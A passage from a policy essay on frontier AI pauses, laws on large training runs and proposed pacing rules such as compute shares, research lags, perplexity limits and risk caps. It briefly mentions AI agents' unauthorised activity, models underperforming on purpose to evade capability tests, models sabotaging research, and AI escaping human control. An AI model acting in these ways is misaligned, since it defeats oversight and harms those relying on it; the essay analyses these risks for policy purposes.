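As thezvi notes, one could read the scores of public models alone as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Even on that reading, there is no slowdown.

The pauses could still have had an effect too small to detect. If OpenAI had stopped completely during both its two-week pause and its September pause, it would have lost about one point on the capabilities index. Differences between individual models can easily hide a loss of that size. For example, the top score rose by 7.5 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Fable 5 in June, about 2.5 points more than the yearly trend predicts.

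Anthropic's summer pause probably affected some of the models in METR's data, but the company still finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Its pretraining delay began after METR had finished collecting data, so any effect will appear in models from 2027.

### Reasons to pause and reasons to continue

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and some of the money it needs for its next chips. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. A company's rivals may also keep going while it pauses, as Meta did during OpenAI's August pause, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

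Investors could add to the pressure. In the fictional scenario mentioned earlier, a pause costs Anthropic perhaps $2 billion of its value every day. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the actual delay, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. Although other news may have contributed to the rise, investors evidently did not expect the delay to be ruinous. A long hold on releases would test investors more, because it affects sales sooner than a delay in pretraining does.

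Security is a strong reason to delay a large training run. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the run without paying for it, and can remove the safeguards. A company in a close race may keep more of its lead by improving security before the run than by starting earlier.

Legal risk also gives AI companies a reason to be cautious. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards, according to thezvi. In his motion, he cites OpenAI's warnings that AI could threaten human survival and presents a court order as the outside restraint that the company says it needs. Companies that warn publicly about AI's dangers but don't act accordingly could therefore have those warnings used against them in court.

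Staff and recruits matter as well, since skilled researchers can easily move to a rival. Amodei writes that many people chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals adopted some of those practices after losing candidates. If he is right, a visible delay can help a company recruit. The employee statement suggests that staff support for delays is strongest at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose pauses are best documented.

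### Whether outsiders can trust the delays

The main complaint about Anthropic's delay is that nobody outside the company can tell whether it changed anything. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asks whether the delay is "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The three unreleased models make this suspicion reasonable but don't confirm it.

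Other commenters argue that lying would be risky, because an employee could expose it, and that moving researchers to safety work is a real sacrifice. Anthropic's stock market listing strengthens the first point, since shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. To measure the delay, outsiders would still need to know when Anthropic had originally planned to begin pretraining.

Anthropic's record on disclosure is mixed. It gave METR access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks and did not pay for the assessment. But it had the right to redact non-public information and withheld most of the key evidence, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster,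 increasing the risks that worry METR, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

That is a fair reason to withhold research methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold details of a delay. A company could let an outside evaluator confirm the planned start date and how it used its chips in the meantime, without publishing anything about how its models work. Anthropic could arrange such a check because it has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

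Some critics also see the delay as a way to gain influence over regulation. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier laboratories would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei writes in the essay Le Pogam was criticising that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both could be right, since a delay can improve safety and also help a company's lobbying. Le Pogam's objection applies mainly to the legislation Amodei proposed in the same essay, and is weaker against a delay that binds only Anthropic.

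If Anthropic starts pretraining in January as scheduled, outsiders still won't know whether it had originally planned to start in November. If it extends the delay while competitors release stronger models, it will be much easier to see what Anthropic gave up by waiting.

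## Laws that apply to large training runs

Anthropic chose the length of its delay and can end it at any time. A law could make such delays compulsory and let officials check that developers comply. Existing laws require much less. Developers of the largest models must plan for serious risks, test their models and report what goes wrong. Some authorities can fine a developer or take its model off the market, but none of these laws expressly lets officials stop a training run.

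### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

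The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer to meet its basic duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its global annual turnover under the Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be up to $1.5 billion.

A request to reduce a risk could force a developer to change how it trains a model, but the strongest measures concern sales. The Act's preamble also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model, although under the same preamble the duties for models with systemic risk should always apply. If the argument succeeded, the developer could keep a model out of Europe and still use it to build the next one.

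California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

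SB 53 also gives some legal force to the safety frameworks described earlier, because a large developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation. If a company commits to a pause in its framework, California can penalise it for not pausing. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the change and a short reason within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute in about 13 minutes. Earlier California proposals went further and included a "kill switch" and outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

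New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for compute and revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

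Illinois legislators passed a third frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes it and the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. He writes that Anthropic supported all three because the risks were still too unclear for stricter rules, but he now thinks transparency is not enough.

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, have no compute threshold. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Training data must come from lawful sources, and authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Research is exempt if the company doesn't offer it to the public in mainland China. These rules are probably a poor guide to how Beijing would respond to a serious incident, since it has already controlled developers' access to chips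 without a law on training.

| Law | Compute threshold | Maximum penalty | Can an authority stop a release? | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 3% of global turnover, or €15 million if higher | Yes, in the EU | Not expressly |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $3 million for a repeat violation | No | No |
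| China's 2023 measures | None | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Yes, in mainland China | Not expressly |

### Why these thresholds don't work as caps

A developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP is a hundred times above the European threshold and ten times above the American ones. Doubling that compute brings no new duties, so these laws give the developer no reason to train with less. A threshold could discourage a smaller company from slightly exceeding it, but that company is not at the frontier.

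A threshold becomes a cap if the law forbids training above it, or allows it only under a condition that no developer can meet. A requirement to prove that a model could never cause serious harm would have this effect. Existing laws instead require developers to assess and manage risks, which all the leading companies say they already do.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve, so lawmakers have made these thresholds adjustable. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and California's technology department must recommend any updates to the state's definitions each year from 2027, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Raising a threshold as models grow would exempt smaller developers from the duties but wouldn't slow the largest ones.

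### How much these laws slow scaling

A law can slow a developer by adding compliance costs, delaying its release in one market, or stopping its work outright. These have very different effects on compute.

Compliance is probably cheap compared with training. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated a cost of about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system, but that figure covers products such as recruitment software and predates the rules on frontier models. A generous guess for a frontier developer might be 200 specialists at $1 million a year each, or $200 million in total. That is about 0.5% of what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its latest quarterly rate. If it all came out of a compute budget that triples every year, the growth of the company's compute would be delayed by less than two days.

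Compliance would cost more if every state wrote different rules. The US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI partly because it fears that such regulation would discourage development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But California and New York use the same thresholds and ask for similar documents, so a developer can reuse much of its compliance work.

Several AI products have been released late in Europe, though the best-known delays came from privacy law. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator asked for more information. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks that spring because the privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, but OpenAI kept operating elsewhere.

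Such delays can leave a developer with less money for chips. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe and releases every new model there two months late. If it sold nothing in Europe during those months, it would lose about 3% of its annual revenue. If it cut compute by the same share, it would fall about 11 days behind. The actual loss would be smaller, because customers would keep paying for the older model.

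The closest a regulator has come to stopping training was in June 2024, when the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on European users' public posts. Meta didn't start using those posts until May 2025. It trained on other data instead, and in July 2024 it released the largest Llama 3.1 model, which took nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

I therefore don't think these laws have noticeably slowed scaling, and the delays they might cause are shorter than some of the pauses companies chose in 2026. The laws' larger effect may be indirect, since incident reports give officials evidence for stricter rules, and developers may find a risk harder to ignore if they must describe it in public.

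### The US federal government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share their safety test results. It did not require them to get permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't override a state law by itself.

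In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the override could have covered three state laws on frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested copying state laws into a federal law and then overriding the states.

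Support for a full override has since weakened. Trahan's revised plan would override weaker state laws but let stricter ones stand. Congress has not settled the question, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

In June, Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Mollenkamp, CQ-Roll Call). His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release (*Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, The Standard). The reviews may be less voluntary in practice, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

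In September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord relies mainly on internal and external auditors, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". His AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

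On 3 December the companies agreed with the task force to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. None of these commitments limits compute. An auditor might find a problem serious enough to justify a pause, but the company would still decide whether to pause.

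Trump has resisted anything that could hold the AI industry back. AP reports that he considers AI critical to global competition and the stock market.

### Bills that could halt or limit large runs

Several bills before Congress, or in draft, would give officials much stronger powers.

| Bill | What it covers | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Block releases, order emergency halts, and limit growth in capabilities or inputs |
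| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Refuse a licence for release |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for larger ones | Block dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Systems trained above 10^26 FLOP | Keep a system off the market if its developer doesn't take part in federal testing |
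| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems trained with at least 10^25 FLOP | Enforce a pause on training until a new department is ready |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the pace of development. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, could make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Those bounds could include a compute cap or, as Hashim and colleagues point out, a ban on fully automated AI research.

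Most of the Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If the best model has a 16-hour horizon when the Act becomes law and that horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 360 hours, or more than two work-months, before CAISI can set any bounds. The emergency power would start almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

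The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that are offered to others and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, which leaves out models still in training. It also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill might not have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Where the bill does apply, defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, less than a fifth of Anthropic's daily spending on compute.

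The AI Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and pay at least $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer that refused could not release its system in the United States, but could apparently keep training it.

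Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily ban training, modifying or fine-tuning systems above 10^25 FLOP. Because the temporary ban covers fine-tuning, developers couldn't use the pause to run reinforcement learning on their existing large models, but they could still run smaller experiments.

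The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. A president who opposed AI could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted development to resume would have good reason to fill them quickly. The permanent ban is also broader than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some people would argue current models already do.

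None of these bills is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. So far the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

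A milder bill on testing and incident reports has better prospects because it might win enough Republican votes, or even Trump's signature. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the Kill Switch Act with a Republican, wants it passed before the current Congress ends. Public pressure may also grow. In a September poll cited by AP, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

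### Who could order a sudden stop today

After a serious incident, the European Commission could seek to have the model withdrawn from the EU market. Article 93 doesn't require it to evaluate the model before requesting a withdrawal, though it may hold talks with the developer first. The developer could challenge the decision in court. European privacy authorities can also act quickly, as Italy's did in 2023, but only over a problem with personal data. In both cases the developer could keep training outside Europe.

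The US president has broad emergency powers, but none designed for training runs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could use it against a foreign developer that rents American chips, but it fits poorly when an American company trains a model in its own data centre. Biden's reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act, which exists mainly to get companies to produce things the country needs. Using that act to stop a training run would stretch its purpose.

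An American developer would have a strong precedent in the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. More recently, the Court has required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress before making decisions of great economic importance. A judge might still let a short, narrow order stand while the case continued, particularly if the danger was obvious.

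State officials can also ask a court to halt a model's development, as Florida's attorney general did with ChatGPT. They would have to persuade a judge that serious harm was likely and that a halt would prevent it. Judges usually prefer the narrowest order that solves the problem, which might mean cutting a model's internet access and letting the run continue. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

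Informal pressure could work faster than any of these powers. The government buys AI services, grants export licences and reviews new models, so a company would find it hard to ignore a direct request from the White House to stop. Developers can also stop without being asked, as OpenAI did when it halted its riskiest work after the Hugging Face attack, long before a regulator could have won a court case. I expect the next sudden stop to begin with a developer's own decision too, and officials to have more influence over when training resumes than over when it stops.

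## Proposed rules for slowing the leading developers

Several proposals from 2026 would limit how fast developers may go even when nothing has gone wrong. The most detailed are in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared in August, about a week after the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement. *How to pace the US frontier* describes four rules for American companies: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a lag on the models used in research, and a cap on assessed risk.

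The group would start with the pause because it is the simplest, replace it with either the shares or the lag, and move to the risk cap once officials can run one. The group is confident that strict limits make sense from roughly the Automated Coder milestone onwards, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start them earlier.

### A pause on frontier training

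During the pause, developers could use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers. They would keep their revenue but have no chips for training or experiments. Auditors could check this fairly easily, because any chip that isn't serving a customer should be idle.

Frontier capability would then barely rise. Developers could soften the effect by generating and storing training data before the pause, and they could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. In this simple form, the pause would also stop any safety research that needs much compute. The group wants the pause only until rules are in place that let training resume.

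### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A longer-lasting rule would set how each developer divides its compute. In the AI Futures Project's example, at least 70% serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including training, experiments and running AIs that do research.

Much research improves both safety and capability, so an auditor would struggle to tell which kind a company was doing. The group proposes requiring companies to publish the results and code from the safety share, with a few approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used those chips for capability research would then pay the full cost of work that benefits its competitors.

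Because the safety research would be published, a company might protect its secrets by keeping its best models and methods out of the experiments, which would make the results less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it to 25% only if the arrangement worked. Even then, the group assumes the published research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would.

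A developer could get around the customer share through a friendly company, which would buy access to the developer's model, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back. To prevent this, the group would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would rely on embedded auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations. These bans would not obviously stop a customer from using the model for AI research and passing the ideas to the developer.

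Officials would also track capability, perhaps with the capabilities index and some private tests, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. This would give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. Auditors could check for hidden ability by briefly training a model on research tasks and seeing whether its score jumped.

### Keeping new models out of research

A rule could limit the AI that developers use to do their research, rather than limiting compute. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers might then get a new model before the developer's own researchers, who usually get it first. The rule would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor.

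The rule slows development most where AI speeds up research most. Someone who doubts that AI will accelerate its own development therefore has little reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to slow almost nothing.

Dario Amodei wants Congress to bar a much more capable model from helping to develop later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This would give people time to study the model first. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a trial version of the rule. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei says the company may lengthen it, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once.

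Both of these waiting periods exempt safety work, so someone has to decide what counts as safety. Anthropic decides this for itself, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes that as a serious gap. The AI Futures Project would allow exemptions only if they didn't make the rule too easy to game. One way to avoid the problem is to confine all safety research to the published share.

If a waiting period applies only to models that are much more capable than the last, a developer could avoid it by releasing many small upgrades to its researchers. Applying the waiting period to every model closes this gap.

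### Which part of takeoff each rule slows

Fixed shares add most of their delay early in the takeoff period, while a lag does more to stretch the end. A model by the economist Li Gan helps to show why. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures capability, F, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that outperforms top experts. It grows at this rate:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

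K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the boost from AI that does research, which rises tenfold over the period. At full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

The table shows how long the developer spends in each half of the capability range. The row for fixed shares uses Gan's setting, which cuts the research share to 7.7%. The last two rows apply the same equation to a developer that always does its research with a model from nine or three months earlier.

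| Rule | Lower half | Upper half | Whole takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18 months |
| Fixed shares | 26.2 months | 3.8 months | 30 months |
| Nine-month lag | 19.6 months | 6.0 months | 25.6 months |
| Three-month lag | 17.1 months | 4.5 months | 21.6 months |

Cutting the research share from 50% to 7.7% makes research about 2.5 times slower for a given amount of total compute. Most of the extra time falls in the lower half, which was already slow. The developer reaches the upper half 11 months behind schedule, and by then its compute has grown a further 3.6-fold, which offsets much of the cut.

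A nine-month lag makes little difference while capability is rising slowly, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one. Once progress speeds up, the same lag means a much larger gap in capability. The lag therefore doubles the time spent in the upper half, whereas fixed shares lengthen that time by about a third.

The AI Futures Project finds the same difference with its own model. It thinks extra time is most valuable late in AI development, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. By that standard, even a lag is poorly targeted, because it slows a well-understood AI system as much as an alarming one.

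If Amodei's 90-day wait applied to every new model, it would work much like the three-month lag and delay the end of takeoff by about three and a half months. A permanent 14-day wait would delay it by only a few weeks.

### Limits based on capability

Amodei also wants regulators to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to compute caps, but has not proposed values for the thresholds. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki goes further towards choosing a measure by suggesting perplexity as a partial basis for shared limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training.

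To calculate it, a tester runs the model through N tokens of text and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The usual formula is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A perfect predictor would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.2 equally likely tokens.

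OpenAI measures this on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's systems began to solve open problems in mathematics when it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce a rapid series of pretraining improvements as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up.

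Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not go past it until they can monitor AI systems well enough. This might require a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Capability would then rise in steps, pausing at each limit until the safety problem was solved. He has not proposed a value or a date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

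Pachocki also wants developers to prepare safety cases for these models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other experts would try to find flaws in it before the model's first use. Because the case would not be due until after training, only the agreed limit could prevent the training run.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, support this part of the plan in a joint essay. They would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

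OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity doesn't register gains from reasoning, which is a large limitation. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

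Perplexity scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. A developer near the limit would want a worse score, and might get one by leaving out training data that resembled the test. Even so, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity calls perplexity a much better guide than compute alone, because it captures improvements in efficiency. It could work as one of several measures, as OpenAI proposes, but not as the only limit.

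In their essay, Altman and Brockman also propose a broader limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if nobody could understand it. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman writes that the limit could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve.

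According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), the two executives say the choice does not belong to AI developers alone and that applying their criteria will take some judgment. No auditor could enforce this limit until someone defines "smarter than people" in a way that others can test.

### A cap on assessed risk

The rules described so far limit speed, compute or capability because these are easier to measure than danger. The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that limits danger directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period will lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep the average below a limit, such as 1% a month.

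A company could meet the limit by slowing down, choosing safer but more expensive methods, monitoring its models more closely, or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. It could go faster when it had strong evidence of safety. If the assessments were accurate, companies would slow down mostly where the risk was greatest.

The 1% figure is very high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project derives its figure from an example in which three companies developing AI at full speed would run a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover and the cap would cut this to about 40%. If each company incurred a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30, so the total depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts.

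Nobody can yet measure such risks to within a percentage point. METR's risk report on AI companies, for example, contains no numerical estimates. A company could get around this rule by persuading or pressuring the assessors, without having to hide chips. Monthly estimates might also give companies little reason to pay for safety research that takes years to produce results.

### Adding a deadline to the cap

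A strict cap could delay AI for years if safety research went badly, so Gan combines it with a deadline. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Gan then uses the model to test whether a developer can meet both the cap and the deadline.

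The monthly hazard, or rate at which catastrophe strikes, is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of operating a model with capability F, and k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Without new safety knowledge, slowing down wouldn't reduce the total danger of advancing to stronger models, and it would expose people to dangerous models for longer. Delay therefore helps mainly by allowing S to grow.

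At full speed, the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan assumes a month of safety research at this level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the developer puts all its compute into safety research, safety knowledge grows only 2.7 times as fast, because the research has diminishing returns.

The cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of operating the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. To bring the hazard down to the cap, S must reach about 4.05, the natural log of that ratio. S can grow by at most 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months.

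The developer has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can fulfill both promises.

Under Gan's main policy, the first year goes entirely to safety research, and capability does not advance. Development then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late.

Compute quadruples during the year of safety research, so the same development path uses 12.5% of the compute instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research, and customers get none until month 30.

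This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

| Policy | Productivity it needs | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
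| Full speed | – | 75% | none |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.0 | 8% | 4.1% |

The inputs are scenario judgments. The 18 months, the 75% and the year of allowable delay all come from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan set the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, to match the group's guess that a risk cap would cut the danger to 40%.

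The result depends heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research. At half that productivity, a developer that obeyed the cap would finish 25 months late, and at a quarter, 52 months late. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of the fixed shares would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a 21-month lag would raise it by 16.8 points. The main policy also relies on early research still protecting much stronger models. If half of that knowledge had lost its value by then, the policy would require more productive safety research than assumed.

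I also doubt that a company could follow the main policy without public money. In the model, compute grows 32-fold in 30 months whatever the company earns, but a developer with no customers would struggle to pay for those chips. The cheaper policy is more realistic because it restores 39% of compute to customers after seven and a half months.

### Objections and replies

The fear that large companies would use regulation to shut out newcomers applies to these rules too. Altman said in July that the hard part was finding a way to slow down without closing the market or appearing to collude, according to Inc. Russia. Amodei's plan spares small companies because it covers only frontier ones, but a newcomer would face the rules just as it became a serious rival.

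Diario TI reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. He argues for both on safety grounds, but they would also make it harder for large companies to protect themselves by shaping a single federal law. He also says some agreements between companies would need government support because of legal obstacles, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Public rules would at least be easier to challenge than a private deal.

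Companies can game any rule that relies on their own reports. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports, but doubts that a regulator could write requirements that would stop an unwilling company from complying only on paper. Embedded evaluators could check what the company does, though thezvi says that developers have so far not given them full employee-like access. Rules that set fixed shares of compute are harder to game, because an auditor can compare a company's claims with what its chips are doing.

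Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei thinks hard about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. The AI Futures Project accepts that a hostile government could abuse a risk cap, because it would be hard to prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A compute share applies equally to every frontier company, which makes favouritism easier to spot. A risk cap could target danger best, but it is also the easiest rule to misuse, which is a good reason to begin with the cruder compute share.

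Slowing AI could also delay medical treatments, scientific discoveries and economic growth. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, therefore proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, incentives would shift its chips and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. The proposal would not slow development below the thresholds, and even above them AI might improve much faster than it does today.

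The think tank has not set the thresholds, so its plan can't yet be tested against the others. For now it recommends preparation that would be useful even if the risks proved small, such as giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and building a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. It also warns that without a prepared plan, a frightened public might demand much blunter measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

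## Rivals that keep going, and agreements between countries
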